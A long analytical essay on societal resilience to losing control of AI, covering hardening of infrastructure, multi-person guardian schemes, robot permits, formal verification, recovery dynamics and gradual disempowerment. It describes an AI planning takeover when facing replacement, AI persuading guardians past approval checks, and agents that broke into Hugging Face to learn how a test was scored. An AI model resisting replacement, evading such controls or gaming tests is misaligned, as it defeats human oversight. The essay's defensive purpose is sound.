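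AI developers have a strong motive to move faster and plenty of control over their pace. A hospital's stock of insulin would probably have little effect on their plans, but a button that was supposed to shut down any AI system might well lead them to speed up. This is guesswork, because nearly all the research on whether safety measures encourage risk-taking concerns injury and health. Its findings may not apply to AI companies, which mostly put other people at risk, whereas drivers who speed because they have seat belts risk their own lives.

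Road safety gives some reason for optimism. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all contributed. Drivers may have taken somewhat more risks in response, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave under competition. Its volunteers, most of them from South Africa and Poland, could choose unsafe development, which was faster and paid better but carried a private risk. They often chose it even when that risk could reach 90%. The volunteers weren't running AI companies, and the result doesn't show what a safety net would add. But it suggests that people in a race may take large risks even without a promise of rescue,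 so withholding resilience would be a poor way to make them careful.

Some advocates of resilience openly want it to make faster AI development possible. Jackson lists support for racing towards more advanced AI among the advantages of resilience, because preparation hedges against the dangers. That may be reasonable for accidents a country can survive, but faster development is a mistake if it makes a takeover more likely.

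*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) argues that if an AI system is certain to fail eventually and keeps getting more powerful, a measure that only postpones the failure could be harmful. In the same way, chalk gives a rock climber who is bound to fall a better grip, so she falls from higher up and is hurt more. Resilience could also make the eventual failure worse if society recovered from each small incident so smoothly that nobody changed how they built AI.

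The argument holds only if failure is inevitable and delay makes it worse, but the climber might use the extra time to fit a rope. Small failures can also teach people how to prevent larger ones, if someone studies them. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* points to aviation, where safety programmes record near misses, and proposes that an agent whose mistake has to be undone should lose some of its reputation score. Regulators could apply the same idea to companies, for example by requiring a pause and an investigation after a serious near miss, even if the recovery went perfectly.

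### Deterring an AI that expects to be stopped

Resilience might also make a hostile takeover less likely to begin. Gruetzemacher argues that an AI system planning one would face more uncertainty if society could manage without its networks and leaders were willing to shut them down. That threat has to be credible, and it won't be if everyone knows a shutdown would kill millions of people.

Military strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an attack less likely to succeed, from deterrence by punishment, which penalizes the attacker for trying. Resilience mostly works by denial. Suppose an AI system values a successful takeover at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and carrying on as before at 30. It will try only if its chance of success is above 30%. If better preparation lowers that chance from 40% to 20%, the system has a reason not to try.

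Suppose the same system learns that its developer will replace it next month with a model that has different aims. Carrying on might then be worth only 5, so it would try at any chance above 5%, and preparation would no longer deter it. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a system in this position may take significant risks. Deterrence could therefore fail when people are about to remove an AI they have stopped trusting, so they should have their containment measures ready before they announce its replacement.

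A patient system might also respond to strong defences by waiting until they weaken. If it expects hospitals to give up their paper records within ten years, it has a reason to behave well until then. In that case, deterrence delays the threat, which helps only if people use the time to improve prevention and maintain their fallbacks.

Other systems may never make the calculation. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have wanted mainly to learn how a test was scored, and a country's food stocks would have done little to discourage them. Accidents can't be deterred. It is also hard to publicise defences without helping an adversary plan around them. Governments could, however, announce that they have tested a shutdown while keeping secret which sites they would cut off first.

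### Layers that fail together

Multiplying the three chances gives the right answer only if each one takes account of the failures before it. The chance that recovery fails must be estimated assuming prevention has already failed, and it may be much higher then than in an ordinary drill. Bengio and colleagues define defence in depth as several layers of independent safeguards, but in practice prevention and recovery often depend on the same things.

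Suppose prevention and recovery each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 1% of the time. Now suppose a shared flaw disables both in 2% of cases, and the rest of their failures have independent causes. Both then fail about 2.7% of the time. Recovery still works nine times out of ten overall, but it fails in more than a quarter of the cases where prevention has failed and people need it.

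Such a flaw could easily arise if the AI that monitors a hospital's systems and the AI that repairs them came from the same model. A hospital that dismisses its most experienced technicians may likewise lose both the people who would have noticed a problem and the people who could have fixed it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer.

One emergency can also weaken the defences against another. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many planes to this one that they could not use separate routes for taxiing and take-off, as they normally would. A war could similarly weaken both prevention and recovery by making governments less willing to share warnings about AI or send each other engineers.

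Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their advice on budgets leaves out interactions like these. In the example above, removing the shared flaw would cut the chance of a double failure from 2.7% to about 0.7%, while halving all the other causes of failed recovery would cut it only to 2.3%. A hospital with money for one improvement might therefore do better to switch to repair tools that don't depend on its monitoring AI than to buy a faster version of its current one.

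## Whether infrastructure can be hardened against highly capable AI

Removing shared flaws makes a hospital's safeguards more independent, but a sufficiently capable AI system could still get past each of them in turn. Hardening means changing infrastructure so that even a very capable attacker has fewer ways to take it over or disable it. Experts disagree about whether hardening could work against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person.

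The case that hardening can work comes mainly from RAND. In a 2025 working paper, Geist and Moon set out to identify physical and mathematical limits that would constrain any computer, however intelligent. Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, propose building safeguards on those limits. They call this a hypothesis and do not claim that any defence would be perfect. The safeguards are meant to block the attacks that are certain to work, so that the AI has to rely on uncertain ones, such as persuading people to help it. Those attacks take time, and each one might expose the AI.

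### Limits that intelligence cannot remove

Suppose a ministry needs to send a power station one of two secret orders, 0 for "keep running" or 1 for "shut down". Beforehand, an official tosses a coin, writes down 0 for heads or 1 for tails, and carries a copy to the station by hand. The ministry later sends its order unchanged if the official wrote 0, and reversed if the official wrote 1. An AI that intercepts a 1 cannot tell whether it is "shut down" sent unchanged or "keep running" reversed. Both results of the toss were equally likely, so the AI knows no more about the order than it did before.

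Engineers call this code a one-time pad, and longer messages need a fresh coin toss for every digit. Greater intelligence does not help to break it, because the intercepted message does not contain the information needed to decode it. But the pad only keeps the order secret, so the station needs a separate way to check that the order is genuine. The pad also stops protecting the order once someone has copied the pad.

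In their main example, Vermeer and Heitzenrater imagine an AI called AIvan trying to intercept a message from Alice to Bob. They assume that AIvan grows more capable, at first finding stored keys and eventually inventing new physics. Alice and Bob respond by moving their keys offline, shielding their equipment so that it leaks no radio signals, adopting encryption designed to resist quantum computers and, as a last defence, using a one-time pad.

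Most codes in daily use depend on a weaker kind of limit. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and a computer that tried a trillion trillion of them every second would need more than 10⁴⁵ years to try them all. But nobody has proved that there is no quicker method, and a very capable AI might find one.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern disputes the broader claim that the difficulty of large computations will keep AI weak. He argues that an AI can use more resources and that a small advantage in intelligence can bring large returns. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's argument requires only that a few specific tasks be infeasible, so it could hold even if AI is strong. But defenders must then ensure that the AI cannot succeed without doing one of those tasks.

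Defenders also face a mathematical limit, because no program can tell, for every AI, whether running it would do harm. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a perfect harm checker existed, someone could take any harmless program, add an instruction to do harm when it stops, and run the checker on the result. The answer would reveal whether the original program stops, which Turing proved no program can always determine. A hospital can avoid this problem by running only programs it can show to be safe, but it will then reject some safe programs too.

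### A permit for robots and a switch for power stations

Gruetzemacher would require autonomous robots to get regular authorisation from infrastructure that people control, so that a loss of control could still be reversed. People could digitally sign permits with a secret key, and a chip in each robot could check signatures but not create them. The chip would stop the robot when its permit expired, whatever the robot's other software did. An AI that seized a million robots would lose them unless people kept renewing their permits.

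Shorter permits stop machines sooner but make them more vulnerable to network failures. Suppose the imaginary hospital's delivery robots have 24-hour permits, with renewals spread evenly through the day. If people stopped renewing them, half the robots would stop within 12 hours and the rest within 24. One-hour permits would stop them much faster, but a two-hour network failure would also stop every robot, including any carrying blood. A person also has to make a real decision about each renewal. If a computer renews the permits automatically, an AI that takes over that computer also controls whether the robots keep running.

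The hand-operated shutdown he proposes for large power stations would also cover distribution networks. Restarting would require two people, each proving their identity physically in more than one way. This would make it harder for an AI to get the power restored by deceiving a single engineer.

A deceived engineer could still use the shutdown switch to black out a city. Also requiring two people for a shutdown would reduce that danger but could delay an urgent one. Gruetzemacher accepts that both proposals have limitations and need much more technical detail. He also insists that planners must design such measures to withstand a hostile AI, because measures that would stop human attackers may not be enough.

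### How much several guardians help

Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest making persuasion harder by requiring several people to approve an action, or by splitting a secret between them so that nobody can use it alone. Suppose a power station can restart only if three people agree, and an AI has a 10% chance of persuading each one. If those chances are independent, it has a 0.1% chance of persuading all three (10% × 10% × 10%).

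Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the guardians share a weakness that lets the AI persuade all of them at once. They might all trust the same forged video call from their director, for example. The AI's chance of success becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5.1%. Adding more guardians with the same weakness could never bring it below 5%. Choosing guardians who work for different organisations and check orders in different ways would help much more.

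More guardians also make it harder to get approval for a genuine request. The table assumes that each guardian is unavailable or wrongly refuses 10% of the time, and that there is no shared weakness. (These figures are illustrative, as are those in the rest of the example.)

| Approvals needed | The AI succeeds | A genuine request fails |
|---|---|---|
| One guardian's | 10% | 10% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27% |
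| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Requiring all three approvals makes sense for restarting a power station that could supply a hostile AI, where a day's delay may be tolerable. But a 27% chance of failure would be far too high for an emergency shutdown.

The AI may also try more than once. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's answer is that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Suppose each failed attempt has a 1% chance of leading a guardian to raise an alarm that ends the whole campaign. The AI's chance of succeeding before that happens is

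0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9%, even if it could otherwise try forever. If the chance of an alarm were 10%, this would fall to about 1%. Adding a fourth guardian would have a similar effect but would make genuine requests harder to approve, so training guardians to report strange requests may be the better investment.

Real attempts would not be independent, because the AI could learn from its failures and the guardians could become more suspicious. The best-known informal test of persuasion is a series of games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, played an AI that tried to talk volunteers into letting it out of a box. He won some games and lost others, which fits the view that persuasion is uncertain. But he played only a few games, and they are weak evidence about an AI more persuasive than any person.

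### What a machine-checked proof covers

Guardians can't protect a system if faulty software lets an AI in without their approval, and AI has become much better at finding faults. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs, each of which made a program break a rule it was supposed to follow. Given only the source code, Claude Opus 4.5 found five, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released about a year later, found 15.

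Part of the improvement may come from memory, because the newer models could name most of the older bugs without seeing the code. On the nine bugs that were unfamiliar to every model, the score rose from one to five, a large increase but on very few bugs.

In separate tests, researchers found a new flaw in Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that checks whether its basic software is genuine. The flaw could have let the chip run unverified software. Gruetzemacher's robots would depend on a similar part to enforce their permits. A mathematical limit protects a digital signature, but the chip that checks the signature can have faults like any other product.

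Defenders can use AI to look for flaws too, but finding many flaws does not show that none are left. Formal verification can rule out certain kinds of flaw by proving mathematically that a program has a particular property. It used to be too expensive for most software. The seL4 kernel, the core of a small operating system, took about 20 person-years to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs that Claude had written for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic worked on the project with Theorem, a verification company.

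The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and look for crashes. Claude turned these tests into mathematical statements of roughly this form:

For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally.

Work on proving software correct uncovered bugs that testing had missed for years, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with an input of about 64 MB, according to a Ukrainian news report, РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could test them all, but a proof covers all of them.

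*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs that would take a person about 17 years to read at one line a second, eight hours a day. Nobody has to read them, because a separate program called Rocq checked them. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, since the checker will reject any invalid proof. People can therefore use proofs from an AI they don't trust, which is very useful if every capable AI is under suspicion.

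Anyone who relies on a machine-checked proof has to trust the program that checked it. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions a bug in the proof checker Lean that, in summer 2026, briefly let it accept a false solution to a famous problem about whole numbers. Checking important proofs with two independently written programs would reduce this danger.

People also have to understand exactly what Claude proved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data to a library, in a model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. They do not cover inputs larger than they allow for, or machines that behave differently from the model, and most hospital computers use other kinds of processor. They also cover only programs that do one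 thing at a time, while many real programs do several at once.

The most important gap is that a program can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing. A hospital's pharmacy software might read every prescription and approve ten times the right dose. It might also carry out instructions from an AI that had obtained a pharmacist's password, because the software would be working as designed.

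Some proofs establish much more. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes a proof that the compiled encryption code in the messaging app Signal does exactly what its specification requires. The team spent most of its effort writing the specification and concluded that, when proofs are easy to produce, "the hard question is what to prove". Even this proof probably would not reveal code added elsewhere in the app to copy people's messages.

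Anthropic's bug test also shows how much the specification matters. Mythos 5 found eight of the 21 bugs when it tried to prove informally that the code was correct, and all 21 when the researchers told it which rule each program was supposed to follow. A hospital that wrote down what its pharmacy software must never do could therefore find many more bugs with an AI reviewer. A rule like "never approve more than this dose of insulin" is easy to write, but nobody knows how to write "people remain in control" in a form that a computer can check.

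### Routes nobody listed

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people would lose to a superintelligence, even if no one can predict how. They compare this to playing a top chess program. You can be confident that it will beat you, but you could predict its moves only if you played as well as it does. If they are right, defenders who have blocked every attack they can think of may still know very little about how safe they are.

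Safeguards based on physical limits are meant to leave an AI with no way to succeed, however intelligent it is, just as even a perfect chess player cannot win with only a king. This reasoning is good for a single, well-defined task, such as restarting one power station without its guardians. It is weaker for society as a whole, because nobody knows all the options an AI would have. An AI that could not restart the power station might pay people to build it another one, or become so useful that nobody wanted to turn it off.

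*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), which favours restricting what AI systems can control and know, considers the related objection that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw that gives access to its most critical functions, and that a superintelligence will find it. This objection is weaker for simpler systems. Suppose defenders find and fix 99% of flaws and the attacker finds all the rest. If a system started with 500 flaws, there is about a 99% chance that at least one remains. If it started with ten, the chance is about 10%. A hand-operated switch has far fewer parts that can go wrong than a power company's control software, so it is a much better last line of defence.

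The same paper discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence could work out a great deal from very little evidence, so keeping information from it would be an unreliable defence. The paper replies that a new theorem gives an AI no physical control until someone builds something that uses it. Building takes materials, equipment and time, which people can monitor. But the paper's model leaves out competition between developers, who might be eager to build whatever the AI designed.

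The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site even though the site's control computers were not connected to the internet. Humans designed Stuxnet, so it would be unwise to expect isolation alone to stop a superintelligence. Vermeer and Heitzenrater would combine isolation with other measures, and they count a safeguard as useful if it delays or exposes an attacker. That standard is reasonable for most security work, but it is less reassuring if the effects of a single successful attack would be permanent, because a delay helps only if people can use it to stop the AI.

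### Hardening fast enough and widely enough

Even good safeguards take years to install. If a country replaces its power equipment every 20 years and hardens only the new equipment, about a quarter will be hardened after five years. In one year, the number of bugs that Claude models found in Anthropic's test tripled. A sudden jump in AI capability could make some designs obsolete before they are fully installed. This is a serious problem for safeguards that depend on complicated software, but much less so for one-time pads or physical switches, which do not weaken as AI improves.

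Verified software also has to be installed on the machines that need it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that suitable tools may not exist or may be costly to use, and that organisations may not adopt verified code even when it exists. AI is making proofs much cheaper, but a hospital may still keep using a scanner whose manufacturer no longer updates its software.

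Another difficulty is the number of systems that would need protection. An AI that wanted to harm people could use infrastructure as a weapon as well as disable it, for example by poisoning a water supply or taking over driverless cars. It might also try to gain access to existing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Adding guardians to everything dangerous would be an enormous task, and most governments would have to believe in the threat before they funded the work. Robot permits would also need wide adoption, because an AI could use robots from any country that did not require permits.

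Governments could still start with the measures that depend least on new technology or foreign cooperation. A regulator could require each large power station to show once a year that its staff can shut it down by hand while its computers are disconnected, and that restarting it takes at least two people. A hired team could then try to talk the staff into breaking the two-person rule. Planners could replace the 10% in the example above with the measured rate at which human attackers succeed, though an AI might well succeed more often.

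## Why recovery may fail when loss of control is global

If an AI system also got past the defenses of hardened power stations, people would have to recover from whatever it did next. The recoveries in Spain, at the shipping company Maersk and at Hugging Face were difficult, but all happened while most of the world was working normally. A loss of control that affected many countries at once could remove several of the conditions that made those recoveries possible.

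### What ordinary recoveries depend on

Most disaster plans assume that help can come from somewhere undamaged. Spain drew power from France and Morocco, and Maersk bought computers from companies that the malware had not reached. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company, which can send another truck if one driver loses control of his, but can no longer deliver on time if an earthquake stops most of its drivers. A hospital that has lost its AI can send patients to the next town only if the hospital there is coping.

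Even a global loss of control would probably leave some places better off than others. Farms that use little machinery or fertiliser would lose less of their harvest, and a region with old, hand-operated equipment might keep its water running. These places could help others, but many of them are poor, and they would need fuel and ships to send food abroad.

Countries would also have less time to recover. After a local disaster, lorries usually bring supplies from elsewhere before stocks run out. In a global shutdown, every country's stocks would start to shrink at once, and every country would need the same spare parts. Manufacturers often take more than a year to deliver a large power transformer even when their factories are working.

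Repair crews also need to know what has failed. They can see a fallen power line, but they can't as easily see changes to software, which an AI system might have made in thousands of organisations. They might also distrust AI tools like the one that helped Hugging Face's investigators. People can take some precautions before they understand the cause, such as disconnecting a waterworks from the internet, but they need to understand it before they rebuild the waterworks' software.

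Recovery also requires people to act together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a society may still have equipment, experts and knowledge but be unable to get them where they are needed. Suppose the hospital's generator is running low on fuel and there is a full tanker ten miles away. The driver gets a call telling him to go to the hospital, then another telling him to go to an army base. If an AI system can imitate voices, he may not know which call to believe, and the hospital may run out of fuel while he tries to find out.

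A hostile AI system, unlike a storm, might attack power lines that crews have just repaired. It might also do nothing for a while. Gruetzemacher thinks that if the authorities restored power but kept networks disconnected, the system would probably stay hidden and people would be very tempted to reconnect them.

Finally, engineers usually learn from earlier failures, but Gruetzemacher finds no historical precedent for a complete collapse of global supply chains, because earlier trade networks were less fragile than today's. Planners therefore don't know which shortages would come first or how people would respond.

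An accident would leave more of these advantages in place than an adversary would. If a shared fault brought down trading and logistics systems around the world, there might be no undamaged region to send help and no precedent to follow, but no adversary would be interfering with the repairs. Engineers could restore one region and use it to help restore the next.

### When repair depends on what still works

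Repair crews need fuel, telephones and food, so they work faster when more of society is functioning. A simple equation shows what follows from this:

dF/dt = rF(1 − F) + h(1 − F) − dF

F is the share of essential services that are working, from 0 to 1, and dF/dt is how fast that share changes per day. The first term on the right is the society's own repair, which has a speed set by r and depends on both what works (F) and what still needs repair (1 − F). The second term is outside help, h, which doesn't depend on how much of the society is working. In the last term, d is the share of working services that fail each day because of continuing damage.

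If r is 0.2 and there is no outside help, repairs restore 5 percentage points a day when half of all services work (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5), but only about 0.4 points when 2% work.

If the damage has stopped, services recover from 1% to 90% in about 34 days without help. Outside help of h = 0.05 shortens this to about 15 days. If the damage continues, services settle at the level where repairs and damage balance. Without help, that level is 1 − d/r, or zero if d is at least as large as r. The table shows where services settle when r is 0.2. (All the figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured r or d for a whole society.)

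| Working services that fail each day (d) | No outside help | Outside help of h = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 75% | 81% |
| 15% | 25% | 50% |
| 25% | 0% | 31% |

In the last row, a society that starts with everything working and gets no help has 24% of its services working after ten days and 5% after 30. With outside help, it stays near 31%. That could still be a disaster, but if the damage stopped, crews could use the remaining services to restore the rest.

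Without outside help, the result depends on whether damage is faster than repair, so slow damage is enough if repair is slow too. Services could collapse without the extraordinary loss of a quarter of all working services every day. If r were only 0.02, damage of 2.5% a day would reduce services to zero. An attacker could also leave d at 5% and slow the repairs, for example by disrupting the crews' telephones. If that lowered r from 0.2 to 0.05, services would gradually decline to zero instead of settling at 75%.

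A country could prepare a partial substitute for outside help by giving one region its own power supply, stocks and communications, and keeping it disconnected in an emergency. The rest of the country could then draw on that region much as Spain drew on France.

The model is too optimistic in one respect, because its services start to recover as soon as the damage stops, however few still work. Real repair crews might stop work to look for food, or run out of parts. Suppose repairs stop once fewer than 10% of services work. With damage of 25% a day and no help, services reach that level after about 21 days. If people stop the damage on day 15, services return to 90% about 20 days later, but if they stop it on day 25, services never recover without outside help.

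The model also treats r and d as fixed, but an adversary could change its methods as people repaired things, and people could learn to protect what they had repaired. F combines services of very different importance, so an F of 75% might mean that the shops are open but the water is off. Like a performance curve, F also doesn't show who controls the services.

### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

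*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes three permanent outcomes that people often discuss together. They can overlap, but each needs its own explanation, and resilience helps against each in a different way.

Human extinction means that everyone dies, so a catastrophe that killed billions of people but left survivors would not qualify. People live in widely scattered places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why all of them would die. Resilience can help by keeping some communities able to feed themselves without imports or electricity. It has to work before or during the catastrophe, because extinction would leave nobody to recover.

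In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the ability to rebuild a viable civilisation. Printed manuals, seeds, hand tools and people who can teach their trades would all be useful, as would any institution that survivors trusted to organise the work.

It would be hard to tell whether a collapse was irreversible. The city of Rome had perhaps a million people in the second century, shrank to a few tens of thousands in the Middle Ages, and passed a million again only in the twentieth century. An observer in the year 1000 might have thought the loss permanent. Because recovery can take this long, anyone who claims a collapse is irreversible has to identify what would keep preventing recovery.

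Permanent disempowerment could happen without a disaster. People might be healthy, numerous and rich, but have no realistic way to change the direction of their society. Stocks of food and fuel would help little, except by making it easier to switch AI systems off. Keeping people who could do the systems' work themselves, and officials who could still overrule or replace the systems, would help more.

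Measures against one outcome can make another more likely. Suppose a country is short of food after a shutdown, and a single AI system could distribute what is left with far fewer deaths than officials could. Using the system might well be right, but if nobody learns to distribute food without it, the country will have avoided famine by becoming more dependent on AI. The government could reduce that danger by having officials supply one district without the system from the start.

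### Refuges and rebuilding

A refuge is a place where a group of people, with supplies and tools, could survive a global catastrophe and later help others rebuild. An island, a mine or a remote farming community might serve as one. Refuges make the most sense against dangers that don't look for survivors.

Suppose ten refuges each have a 20% chance of surviving a pandemic, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Now suppose the danger is an AI system that is trying to kill everyone, and that it has a 50% chance of finding all ten, perhaps through satellite images and purchase records. If the refuges' chances are otherwise the same, the chance that at least one survives is about 45%. Building more refuges of the same kind could never raise that chance above 50%.

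Distance also protects a country less from an AI system than from a virus. Australia did well in an earlier comparison of places that might withstand a global catastrophe, but an AI system could reach computers there as easily as anywhere else.

People in a refuge would also need to know when to come out. After a pandemic, they could listen for radio broadcasts saying that it was over, but a hostile AI system could fake the broadcasts. They could agree on a secret code beforehand with people outside, but this would work only if someone who knew the code survived and stayed free to use it. Keeping a refuge secret would make it harder for the AI system to find, but other survivors wouldn't know where to go for seeds or tools.

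On recovery from the collapse of civilisation, Gruetzemacher cites Pilditch and colleagues (2024) for the idea that a faster recovery reduces the risk of a permanent loss. He cites Belfield (2023) for the idea that the quality of the recovery also matters, including whether people preserve reliable knowledge and restore democratic government.

Most of this research assumes that the original danger is over. After a nuclear war or a pandemic, survivors who repair a power station get more electricity. If a hostile AI system is still present, they may also be restoring something it needs. To avoid this, they might have to rebuild for years without networked computers, which would slow the rest of the recovery. Recovering as fast as possible is therefore good advice for most catastrophes, but it could be dangerous here unless survivors know that the system is gone.

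Belfield's concern about the quality of recovery applies whether or not an adversary remains. Even without one, survivors who had lost reliable knowledge of what caused the catastrophe might rebuild the same AI systems.

### Losing control while everything works

Jan Kulveit and co-authors used the term "gradual disempowerment" in 2025 for a loss of control that requires neither an attack nor a sudden advance in AI. They argue that governments and companies have always needed people. Governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have some reason to keep people healthy and educated, and to listen when people strike or protest. Companies need customers and staff. If AI systems did most of the work, these reasons would weaken, and institutions could drift away from what people want without anyone intending it.

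Changes in one part of society could speed up changes in another. A company that replaces its staff with AI might become richer and lobby for laws that make replacing staff easier. AI-written news and entertainment might then persuade people that the new laws were a good idea. Kulveit and co-authors think this could end in permanent disempowerment and concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

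*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how reliance on AI could become too dangerous to reverse. Once AI systems set the pace of work, an organisation needs more AI to keep up. Each step looks like a sensible decision to save time or money. Eventually, people cannot remove AI from essential infrastructure without risking collapse, and they have lost the skills to take over. An army may be unable to remove its AI without leaving the country open to attack.

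The imaginary hospital could go through this while treating every patient on time. Suppose that in its first year with AI, it could still treat 90% of its patients if it switched off all its AI, and that this share falls by a tenth each year as staff leave and lose practice. Suppose also that patients start to die for lack of care if the share drops below 50%. After six years, the share is about 48%. The hospital can no longer switch off its AI safely, although it never decided to give up that option.

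Most alarms would stay silent, because they go off only when a service fails. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that subtle losses of control "might not be detected before human authority has been ceded". It suggests methods like those used to study a group of people over many years. The hospital could similarly compare the results of its practice days without AI from year to year.

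Some changes may also persist after people remove their cause. Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment with roughly 5,000 users of the social network X. Turning on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change remained after they returned to a chronological feed. This suggests that switching off an AI system may not undo its influence on what people want, although this is one experiment on one network, and a change of opinion is not a loss of control.

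### Doubts about gradual disempowerment

Critics doubt that people would let this process run to its end. If AI systems honestly served their users, people could ask them where a new law or business practice would lead, and vote accordingly. A politician who promised to spend money on people would find it easy to campaign against one who neglected them. Shareholders would still own the companies and could replace managers who ignored their interests.

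Some critics expect power to end up with a small group of people rather than with AI. For everyone else, this might feel much the same as losing power to AI. But someone could still turn the systems off, so a change of government could in principle fix the problem.

The control people have now is also easy to exaggerate. In a democracy, a majority of citizens can't simply order a company to close a data centre, because the law protects the company. A fair test would therefore be whether people are losing the influence they actually have, such as the ability to vote out a government or change a law.

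*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. But AI needs chips, electricity and investment, so if it damaged the economy or the state badly enough, progress might stall and give people time to regain control. This objection is weaker if the economy keeps growing while people lose influence, since nothing would then interrupt the supply of chips.

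A coauthor of the original paper responded to the point about honest AI in a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Even if everyone had a fully loyal AI representative, those representatives might be unable to solve collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. In the comment's example, several small states are in an arms race. Very capable AI diplomats might negotiate an end to it, but they might also compete to make threats they couldn't take back, or advise against a deal because it could leave their own side powerless later.

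The author was not certain, and said the crux was whether such problems get easier or harder "as everyone gets smarter together". Honest advice would help a lot if people were losing control because they hadn't noticed. It would do less for a hospital that knew it was becoming dependent but would lose its funding to a cheaper rival if it kept more staff.

### Few chances to practise

Engineers have made power grids safer by studying one blackout after another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July, says that building resilience to AI disruptions "benefits from iteration while also offering few opportunities for it". It recommends managing today's harms partly to learn before larger ones arrive.

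According to the Consensus, new AI models abruptly increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Organisations have to repair these flaws anyway. If they recorded how long each repair took and what delayed it, they would be better prepared for an AI system that exploited such flaws on its own.

Organisations can learn only so much from local failures, because the rest of the world is there to help. A hospital that recovers from ransomware by hiring specialists doesn't learn whether it could recover without them. Exercise organisers could remove that help by asking a hospital, a waterworks and a telephone company in one region to rebuild a test system together in a week, without AI or anyone from outside. The test would be small, but it would show whether they were relying on the same engineers.

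A good record of recovery can also be misleading. Most of the successes may be recoveries from accidents, as in the earlier example of two routes, and these provide almost no evidence about recovery from hostile takeovers.

A long period without failures is weak evidence too. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough capability and access for a single malfunction to set off a serious loss of control. If the chance of such a malfunction were 1% a year, society would have an 82% chance of getting through 20 years without one. At 5% a year, it would still have a 36% chance. The risk may also change each time someone gives the systems a new task or more access, so a record of 20 years without a malfunction might reflect conditions that no longer exist. Stix and colleagues therefore advise avoiding this state, or delaying it for as long as possible.

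People's response to a small failure can also cause a larger one. Chin and colleagues imagine a country whose AI system for monitoring the border becomes unreliable. The government sends troops to replace it while engineers make repairs. The neighbouring country takes this as preparation for an attack, and a fixable fault leads to a war from which the two countries may not recover.

### Why many failures may still be recoverable

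Most losses of control are partial. Chin and colleagues point out that people often regain control once they fix the fault, as when a truck skids on a wet road and the driver recovers, slows down and arrives safely. A failure can also be global without affecting everything. If AI systems that set prices failed in every country, shops might close for days while farms, hospitals and water supplies kept running.

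But the same paper argues that humanity's loss of control could be irreversible in extreme cases. Civilisation has been resilient partly because peoples and institutions failed for different reasons and at different times. If they all depend on similar AI models, they may make the same mistakes at once. By late 2025, three companies held an estimated 88% of the market for large language models that businesses build into their own software.

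*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* raises a separate objection to arguments that move from serious harm to extinction. Evidence that a failure can spread from the power grid to hospitals doesn't show that nobody could survive or repair it, so each step needs its own support. This is a good reason to distrust a detailed story of how everyone dies. It is less reassuring about disempowerment, which could happen without mass deaths or a grid failure.

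Early mistakes may also be correctable. Chin and colleagues describe how the payments company Klarna introduced an AI assistant that reportedly did the work of 700 customer service agents. It dealt with routine questions quickly, but service got much worse in unusual cases, and the chief executive promised to hire people again. Klarna noticed the problem because customers complained, and it could go back to using people because some still knew how to do the job. If AI had handled customer service everywhere for 20 years, a company in the same position might find nobody with the skills to do it.

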